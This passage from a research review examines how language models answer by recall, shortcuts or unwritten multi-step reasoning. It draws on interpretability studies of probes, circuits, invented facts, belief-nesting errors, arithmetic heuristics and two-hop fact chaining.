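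Nabi also found that the separating direction changed with training. The study compared the small model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The questions were still perfectly separable, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Some of this change may mean little, because many directions can separate questions that differ so much. Even in the original model, directions calculated in two different ways had an average similarity of 0.85. Still, anyone using a direction to monitor a model would have to check it again after further training.

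### Circuits for different tasks overlap

Researchers can also look for separate parts by extracting circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five open models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and finding a name in a sentence. For each example, they used an automatic method to estimate how much every component contributed to the answer, then kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the task's examples.

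When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were important but not specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit usually lowered accuracy more than disabling random components, but disabling another task's circuit lowered it nearly as much. The average gap in accuracy between disabling a task's own circuit and another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

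This casts doubt on claims that particular layers or heads handle reasoning. If every task needs a component, disabling it will harm reasoning, but that doesn't show the component is specialized for reasoning. The recall and reasoning experiment on Qwen checked for this by testing both kinds of task, but it used only 30 questions of each.

Individual neurons gave a different result. Disabling a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 percentage points more damage than disabling another task's. However, which neurons mattered varied greatly between examples, and the task's shared circuit typically included only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example. Recall and inference might therefore use different neurons even if they share layers, although none of the six tasks was designed to compare them.

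Addition was a partial exception to the overlap. Disabling only the components unique to the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that arithmetic relies on specialised structure.

The choice of method also influences which circuit is found, and in a comparison by Li and Subramani it mattered more than the task did. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical circuits. The average overlap was 0.23 between circuits that the two methods found for the same task, and 0.56 between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

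Averaging over many examples can also hide separate routes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks and found that circuits from one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other. It also found that the usual procedure, applied to a mix of two tasks, produced a single circuit that combined both mechanisms. If a model recalls half of the answers in a test and infers the rest, the resulting circuit could blend the two routes in the same way. Overlap between circuits would then be weak evidence about whether the routes are separate.

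### Readable directions and causal directions

Even if a probe could distinguish recall from inference without relying on the wording of the question, the model might not use the direction that the probe reads. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best one for controlling it.

The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a concept adds 1 to activation A and doesn't affect activation B, but random noise adds the same amount to both. The best way to detect the concept is to calculate A minus B, which cancels the noise. But pushing the model along "A minus B" would also change B, which has nothing to do with the concept. Hong and colleagues used the kind of direction given by the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which in this example would point along A alone.

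*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. A probe that used all the activations at layer 8 perfectly distinguished questions about navigation from questions about Boolean logic. The direction with the strongest measured effect on spatial reasoning distinguished them with only 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Random directions averaged 82.5%, which also shows how easy it is to tell two tasks apart from a model's activations.

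A probe can rely on features the model uses as well as features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) studied written reasoning and found that probes could read a good deal from the activations about whether the model would reach a correct answer, but cautioned that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering.

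Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too quickly that a model doesn't need some information. A model can hold the same information in several directions, so it may still work after they remove one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is gone. In its experiments, erasing all the directions that a linear probe could use showed that the models depended on the information.

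A probe can predict errors from a signal that the model doesn't use, as long as the signal correlates with errors. But that signal may just be the wording of the question. A probe that has learned to recognise school mathematics would give the same reading whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it, though a route signal is supposed to distinguish these cases.

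## How does a model err when it answers by recall or shortcut?

A model that answers by recall or shortcut can invent a fact about a name it has little information about, skip a step the question requires, answer an easier question instead, or repeat a familiar pattern when some detail rules it out. Shortcuts also produce many right answers, so taking one is not in itself an error. Researchers have looked inside models to study invented facts, some skipped steps and arithmetic. For nested sentences and medical exam questions, they have relied only on the models' output to infer how the models reached their answers.

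### Inventing a fact about a familiar name

When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar to the model, but a sentence like this normally ends with a sport, so it guesses one. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such a person.

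Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produces the first word of that apology. The question's mention of sport activates features that favour naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features active in any chat with a user help activate this group, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

The model declines to answer by default, but it answers when recognition suppresses that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate others that represent a known person or a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, which then no longer block the answer "basketball".

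The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit also suggests how the model can go wrong without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, but none were for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer the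 Karpathy question too.

So the model appears to have answered as if recognising the name meant knowing the answer. It isn't clear whether Haiku had no correct title stored or failed to retrieve one, but in either case a working check would have made it decline. The error also fits a pattern in which the model, once committed to answering, gives something consistent with what it does know, such as a well-known paper on the right subject.

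The evidence for the circuit is good but incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, though one might have expected it to. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also traced only one invented answer that arose naturally. The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. That difference might serve as a warning sign, but two names are too few to show how often it would be right.

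### Skipping the middle step

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth?" has two steps, finding the bridge entity (1984) and then the host country (the United States). A model could also answer "the United States" just because Johansson is American. The same shortcut would give the wrong answer for Christina Aguilera, an American born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games.

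In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested models on two-step questions after removing those that a direct association could answer. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three, according to the survey by Pan and colleagues. On the removed questions, the bridge entity, which links the two steps, was also missing from the models' activations, so much of their apparent skill at two-step questions did not come from inference.

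Shortcuts can also show up when researchers edit a fact stored in a model. Pan and colleagues found that some edits failed to carry over to two-step questions because certain neurons linked the first item directly to the last. Suppose someone edited a model to give Houston as the capital of Texas. If the model had a direct link from Dallas to "Austin", it could still answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. That inconsistency would reveal a shortcut that could not be detected from the original correct answer.

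Another way to exclude shortcuts is to train models on made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes doing this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one. No existing text connected the two ends of the chain, so those successes are strong evidence of latent chaining. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in brief fine-tuning may be stored differently from one the model saw many times in ordinary text.

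In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) returned to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts would have reason to mention the two together. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

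GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models extra tokens to process but no useful information. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that returned reasoning text as wrong. This method may have missed some hidden reasoning, though the chance is small.

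By September 2026 the limit had risen again. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and found that GPT-6 Astra could often handle four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was informal, and Subramani acknowledges that Astra may have occasionally skipped a step. But the model is unlikely to have memorised whole answers, because the questions were new.

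Latent chaining is still difficult for models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports controlled training runs of 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of text. The researchers then gave the models three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall any from training. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

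How to interpret a right answer to a two-step question therefore depends on the model. When a small or older model answers correctly, a shortcut is often the more likely explanation, whereas a model like Astra probably did some chaining if the question was newly written. The result from 2024 no longer describes what the strongest models can do.

### Answering a shallower question

A model can also skip a step by answering a simpler question contained in the one it was asked. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with stories about what people think other people think.

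Suppose Amy and Ben put a cake in the fridge together. Ben goes out, and Amy moves the cake to the oven. Later, while Amy is away, Ben comes back and moves it to the cupboard. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? The answer is the fridge, because Amy doesn't know that Ben came back. "The oven" answers a shallower question, where Amy thinks the cake is, and "the cupboard" is where Ben thinks it is.

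You et al. built questions with up to five such layers and checked that a different event in the story settled each layer. Without written reasoning, four leading models averaged 73.5% on questions with one layer and 20.0% on questions with four. GPT-6 Sol did best on four layers, with 32.5%. Twenty human volunteers, who could not reread the stories, scored 6.7%.

The researchers could examine the internals of only two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shallower question. These percentages are less conclusive than they seem, because a four-layer question contains three shallower ones and the multiple-choice version of the test lists only five wrong places. If the three shallower answers are all different and all on the list, someone picking wrong places at random would match one of them 60%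 of the time.

The interventions provide better evidence. You et al. blocked the model from using one paragraph of the story while it processed the question and answer, then measured how much less likely its original answer became. The table shows the average drops in *nats*, a logarithmic unit in which a drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7 and a drop of 12 divides it by about 160,000.

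| Original answer | Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | One that settles a shallower question | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Matches a shallower question | The one that settles that shallower question | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Matches a shallower question | The one that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

As expected, hiding the paragraph about the oven matters, because a model that answers "the oven" has to get the word from somewhere. The last row is more informative, because hiding the decisive paragraph made almost no difference to how likely the wrong answer was. If the model had weighed that paragraph against the wrong evidence and chosen badly, hiding it should have changed that likelihood, so the result suggests that the decisive paragraph played little part in these errors.

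The study also shows how a poorly designed test can hide the problem. In an older benchmark called Hi-ToM, 85% of the four-layer questions have the same answer as a shallower question or as "Where is the object really?", so a model that always stopped early would look very capable. On the new test's questions with two or more layers, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen got 56% when some such shortcut led to the right answer. Both got 10% when none did.

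### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic doesn't fit neatly into either recall or inference. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama 3 8B and three other open models solve problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. They found that the models used many narrow rules, each of which made some answers slightly more likely, rather than a stored answer for each problem or a general procedure like the one taught in schools.

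In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From about the middle of the network onward, neurons in the MLPs respond to patterns in those numbers. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

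The table shows how such rules could produce 158. The rule for results between 150 and 180 comes from the study, but the other two rules and all the scores are invented.

| Rule that 226 − 68 activates | Added to 148 | Added to 158 | Added to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Final digits 6 and 8 give a final 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
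| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No single rule identifies 158, but 158 gets the highest total when the rules are combined. Haiku added 36 and 59 similarly, using one path to estimate the sum's size and another to find its last digit.

To confirm that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It did not fall to zero, partly because the other rules still made the right answer more likely.

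Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model gets sums wrong mainly because its rules are too weak or fail to respond when they should. They compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the rules gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost in the sums it got wrong. The comparison did not support the idea that errors occur because the model has too few rules for some sums. If the third rule in the table were missing, 158 and 168 would tie, and the model might answer 168, but the sums it got wrong had more applicable rules on average.

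That conclusion is plausible, but the difference was slight and the sample small. The comparison also covered only the boost to the right answer. In the table, 158 would lose if another rule added 2 points to 168, even though 158's total stayed at 5. To explain a particular error, one would need to know which rules boosted the wrong number.

Pan and colleagues describe a simpler arithmetic shortcut, in which models treated the order of the numbers as irrelevant. This works for 7 + 3 but not for 7 − 3, where swapping the numbers changes the answer. The models did well when the problems followed a fixed template and failed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

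### Sentences that describe unlikely events

In the next group of studies, researchers changed a familiar pattern and inferred from the drop in accuracy that the models had relied on the pattern. They did not look inside the models.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences with one clause nested inside another. A reader of "The cat that the dog chased meowed" can work out who chased whom from the grammar, or can just assume that dogs chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar, but everyday knowledge wrongly suggests that the mailman, rather than the waiter, delivered the mail.

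Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Accuracy fell from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. At the first two levels, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. From the third level on, they did better on plausible ones, and by the sixth the average gap was more than nine percentage points. The researchers conclude that as sentences get harder, models increasingly replace grammatical analysis with guesses about what usually happens.

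This would be important for predicting errors, because it implies that a model falls back on shortcuts when inference becomes difficult. But the two sets of sentences differ in more than plausibility. To make the implausible ones, the researchers paired each noun with a verb that suits a different noun, which produced strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". Such verbs are rare and awkward, so a model might lose track of them even if it never guessed from world knowledge.

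However, the models did worse on plausible sentences for one type of question, which asked what happened as a result of someone's action. Perhaps a model is more likely to add a typical consequence that the sentence doesn't mention when the scene is ordinary, but the accuracy figures can't confirm that. The comparison with people is too small to help much, since 24 volunteers each read a single sentence.

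### Medical questions without the familiar answer

On multiple-choice exams, a model can also take a shortcut by recognising the right option without working out why it is right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option in questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 questions. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering both versions.

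| Model | Correct on the original 68 | Correct on the altered 68 | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

Every model did worse on the altered version, but that version also requires a harder judgement. The original only requires picking the best option, while the altered version requires being sure that every remaining option is wrong. A careful reasoner might well settle for a treatment that was reasonable but not ideal. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that really reasoned would have kept its score. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped.

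Newer models still do better when they see the answer choices. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks with and without the choices. Two models specialised for medicine lost the most without them, 40.0 and 37.6 points. When shown only the choices and asked to reconstruct the question, the strongest models succeeded about 25% of the time. Four choices can reveal a question's subject, but reconstructing the question itself is much easier for a model that has seen it in training. The models may therefore get some answers right by recalling the exam directly.

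*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 new questions in which the familiar response is wrong. In one, a patient born without a brain takes a blood thinner, a drug that in exam questions often leads to bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still treated a brain bleed as possible and cited the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording, which the missing brain already explains. In another question, the patient's blood pressure reading came from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual practice of rechecking a doubtful reading and proposed using a forehead blood pressure cuff, which does not exist.

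The best models in the study scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the models' errors, because a majority of a three-physician panel had judged that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question. The five physicians' errors show that the questions were hard for people too. Three models specialised for medicine had some of the weakest scores, getting almost nothing right because their answers went off topic.

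The models often repeated the same errors. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times with trivial changes to the patient's age, and used agreement between the answers to measure confidence. The leading models' answers agreed far more often than their accuracy justified. This fits the idea that a strong association determines the answer every time, and it means that repeating a question is a poor way to catch this kind of mistake.

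Models can fail on the same kind of misleading question in different ways. *MedEinst* (2026) sorts the errors of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B on misleading diagnostic cases by what each model wrote about the decisive finding. Some answers never mentioned the finding, while others mentioned it but kept the most common diagnosis. More advanced models, such as GPT-5, also invented a mechanism to make the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. These errors would need different remedies, since a reminder to look at the finding would help only a model that had overlooked it.

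But the sorting relies on written reasoning. A model may process a finding without writing about it, or settle on a diagnosis before it begins to write and then explain the finding away. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, including for its own errors, and human experts checked a subset.

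## How does a model err when it chains steps without writing them down?

A model can store both facts needed to answer a two-step question and still get the answer wrong. It may fail to retrieve the first fact, retrieve it too late, fail to use it, or give the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) as the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether these errors occur because the model runs out of layers or because it recalls the later facts too weakly. Experiments on small models suggest that a model may also store the second fact where its upper layers can't use it. Most of this work used models far weaker than the best models of 2026, which can sometimes chain four or five steps.

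### Knowing two facts and combining them

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, could combine known facts without writing out their reasoning. A typical question was "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers used a chain of facts only if the model could state each fact when asked for it directly, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. The models got only 37% to 64% of the two-step questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

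The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Every person and place had an invented name, so that memory wouldn't help, and the prompt also contained 16 decoy chains. All three models answered every two-step question correctly, and at least 94% of the three-step ones. At six steps, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance. So these models can follow a short chain, and much of their trouble with remembered facts must come from having to retrieve them along the way.

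Smaller models can struggle to chain steps without writing them down even when the prompt contains every fact they need, as the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* did. None of the alternative network designs the researchers tried made two-step answers reliable.

### One question, layer by layer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by latent chaining, a model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters process questions like this. They first removed any question that a model could still answer with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model might be using a shortcut. They then compared the questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

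To find out what an activation represented, the researchers copied it into another prompt that listed several names with a short description of each. The copy replaced the next name, and the model continued the text. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the researchers counted Lennon as readable from that activation. The table shows the average layer at which each item first became readable in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

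| What became readable, and where | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Bridge entity, at the final "is" | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Correct answer, at the final "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers identify Lennon at the word "Imagine", the middle layers carry that information to the end of the sentence, and later layers use it to find Yoko Ono. Stopping the final position from drawing on "Imagine" changed the output mostly when they did it in the middle layers.

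The chain can break at any of these stages. The model might never retrieve Lennon, although this is hard to establish from the readings. The intermediate answer, such as Lennon at "Imagine", was readable in only 46% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, so the method clearly misses many retrievals.

The model might also retrieve Lennon too late. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later when the answer was wrong. It also appeared later in three of the other models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the remaining two it appeared slightly earlier, so late retrieval can't explain all the failures.

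A third possibility is that the model retrieves Lennon but doesn't use him. The bridge entity was readable in 41% to 78% of the questions the models got wrong. Pan and colleagues describe a similar finding for Llama 2 models, which reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply the second fact to it.

Finally, the model might answer "John Lennon". Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the higher layers sometimes favoured the bridge entity over the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of error, answering "Texas", when researchers suppressed its features for "capital". The 2025 study greatly improved accuracy by letting lower layers reuse information that higher layers had computed at other positions.

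Only this last failure leaves an obvious sign in the output. Any of the other three could produce the name of some other musician's wife, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone which had happened.

### Running part of the model again

Biran and colleagues suspected that the models were finding the bridge entity after passing the layers that held the second fact. They tested this with *back-patching*, which works as follows:

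1. Run the question and save the activation at one position in a later layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the question again, but insert the saved activation at the same position in an earlier layer, say layer 8.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

Back-patching lets the model process its half-finished result with some of the same layers a second time. Depending on the model and the position, this could produce the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had got wrong. Biran and colleagues took this as support for the idea that a model can run out of layers, or have to look up the second fact in layers that don't contain it.

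However, Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and with that many attempts, some repairs may have been luck. The same rule explains why accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the models had originally answered correctly. At least one patch left each correct answer intact, but others may have ruined it. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

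Back-patching also gives the model both more layers of computation and renewed access to whatever the lower layers store, so its success doesn't show which of the two the model lacked.

### Too late or too weak?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that the stages happen in a neat sequence. They applied the same reading method to two-, three- and four-step questions in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. If a model completes one step before starting the next, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. The table shows their results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The last column covers only questions in which both items were readable.

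| Steps | Average layer for first bridge entity | Average layer for final answer | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On the longest questions, the answer was usually readable before the first bridge entity. That is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes. The averages for two-step questions agree with Biran and colleagues' findings, which may be why earlier studies, mostly of two-step questions, missed the effect.

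The reversal may be less general than Liu and colleagues suggest. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came first on average at every length. Readings from early layers are also noisy and can include common countries or cities by coincidence. When Liu and colleagues discarded the readings least related to the question, the four-step averages in Llama 3 8B nearly tied, at 5.9 and 5.8. They also required the model to know every fact in a chain, but that doesn't rule out a direct association between the first item and the answer.

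In their own account, direct associations are part of the normal process. Early layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, including facts that belong to later steps. Deeper attention layers then extract the one that answers the question. Leaving out minor routes, the probability of a correct answer is approximately:

P(correct) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(step 1) × … × P(step n) + P(direct) × P(correct if direct)

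As an invented example, suppose a model takes the stepwise route 70% of the time and gets each step right 80% of the time, while the direct route is right half the time however many steps the question has. On two-step questions, the model answers 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 45% correctly by the stepwise route and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% by the direct route. On four-step questions, the stepwise figure falls to 29% and the direct figure stays at 15%. The direct route's share of correct answers rises from a quarter to about a third, so it could matter more on longer questions.

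Liu and colleagues attribute wrong answers to weak recall and weak extraction. Based on their counts, Llama 3 8B failed 41% of the two-step questions for which it knew every fact, and 59% of both the three-step and the four-step questions. In these failures, facts from the later steps were less often readable in the early layers, which they interpret as weak recall. In the deeper layers, the correct answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities, which they interpret as weak extraction. Weak extraction could also explain why a model sometimes answers with the bridge entity.

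Their intervention gives the account only partial support. They replaced activations in a normal run with activations from a run in which they had garbled the first item. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations had a larger effect at the end of the question than at the first item. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much smaller at the end. The early answer was most prominent in Llama 3 8B, but the early signal at the end of the question had more influence in GPT-J, so an answer that is readable early in Llama 3 8B may contribute little to the model's final output.

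If depth is the main limit, the bridge entity should appear late in wrong answers, and accuracy should depend on the number of steps and layers. If recall is the main limit, traces of the needed facts should be weak, and accuracy should be higher for better-known facts even when the number of steps stays the same. The internal data are not enough to tell which limit is the main one. Both can explain why back-patching works, though Liu and colleagues think it works by strengthening weak recall in the early layers. A weak trace that builds up gradually will also become readable late, so the reading method can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

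Greenblatt's tests in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* suggest that depth isn't the only limit. On two-step questions, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The prompts also included filler, a count from 1 to 300, which had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. In an ordinary transformer, such filler gives the model more positions but no more layers.

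Greenblatt also found that models have particular trouble using a result they have just computed. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 86% of questions that required adding two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it got 7% right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain drops this large.

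### Why a known fact can be out of reach

A real model's training history is too complicated to show why the model can't use a fact it knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, therefore trained an eight-layer model from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model learned every fact individually and saw 273,600 two-step examples. The researchers left 2,000 of the facts out of all the two-step examples, so the model never practised combining those facts with others.

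They also trained a *looped* version, in which the top four layers use the same learned numbers as the bottom four. The table shows how often each model correctly answered new two-step questions.

| First fact practised in chains | Second fact practised in chains | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | almost 0% | 97% |
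| No | No | almost 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model failed almost every time when the second fact in a chain was unpractised, but an unpractised first fact did little harm. The researchers traced this to how the model answers a question about a single fact. The lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, which they have to do when it comes second in a chain.

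Two further tests support this explanation. Blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on accuracy for single facts but reduced it to nearly zero for two-step questions. Training just the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal activations instead of words, made the model much better at using those facts as the second step.

Looping works because it gives the upper layers everything the lower layers have learned. The looped model still processes each question through eight layers, so its success favours one version of the argument in *Hopping Too Late*, that the upper layers lack the fact, over the simpler idea that the model has too few layers. The size of the improvement is less certain, because in an appendix to the paper the looped model scores only 80% and 60% on the two kinds of question with an unpractised first fact. On questions built from real facts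 in ordinary language, looped models scored between 62% and 79% when the second fact was unpractised.

This could help explain why the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could combine a made-up fact with a real one but not with another made-up one. Ordinary text gives a model many chances to use a real fact as part of a longer inference.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, also found a mismatch, but between the bridge entity, b, as an output and as an input. They trained small models to go from a to b and from b to c, without any two-step examples. When they took the activation that the model produced for b as an answer and inserted it where b would appear in a question, the model could not continue to c. Training had not required it to treat the two versions of b as the same.

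To address this, they added examples in which the model repeats b, a method they call an *identity bridge*. Models with modern designs then answered nearly all the two-step questions when each starting item led to only one answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the number of possible chains from each starting item to nine.

But these successes may not be latent chaining, because a model with a single layer and no selective attention could also solve the simplest version. For each possible answer, it adds up a score from every word in the question. The invented scores below show how it could get from a1 to c1, where r1 and r2 are the two relations.

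| Word in the question | Score for b1 | Score for c1 | Score for c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| r1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The relation r2 boosts every c equally, so the model picks c1 only because a1 already gives it a small advantage. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest setting, training with the identity bridge creates this advantage. The model takes a shortcut by linking a1 directly to c1, even though no training example paired them. Stronger constraints on the size of the model's weights improved accuracy on the harder versions and brought the activation for "a1, r1" closer to the one for b1, which looks more like real chaining.

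Lin and colleagues also report signs of these shortcuts in larger pretrained models that they fine-tuned on single facts. When a model then answered a two-step question correctly, it had also become more likely to give the same answer to a prompt that left out the middle relation, such as one about where a novel "was born". This is weaker evidence than the proof, because a model could work out that the prompt must refer to the novel's author.

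### How far the strongest models get

In Greenblatt's tests, published in January 2026, no model did much better than chance on four-step questions, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4 got only 7% and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. One set of questions by Subramani starts from Belgrade, whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and then name the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions identify Belgrade in increasingly indirect ways.

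| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's score fell from 62% to 20% when it had to retrieve Einstein's birthplace first, even though that is a well-known fact. Astra still errs when it chains steps without writing them down, but its errors appear on longer chains. The figures come from 20 or 50 attempts at each version of one question, so they illustrate the limit but measure it only roughly.

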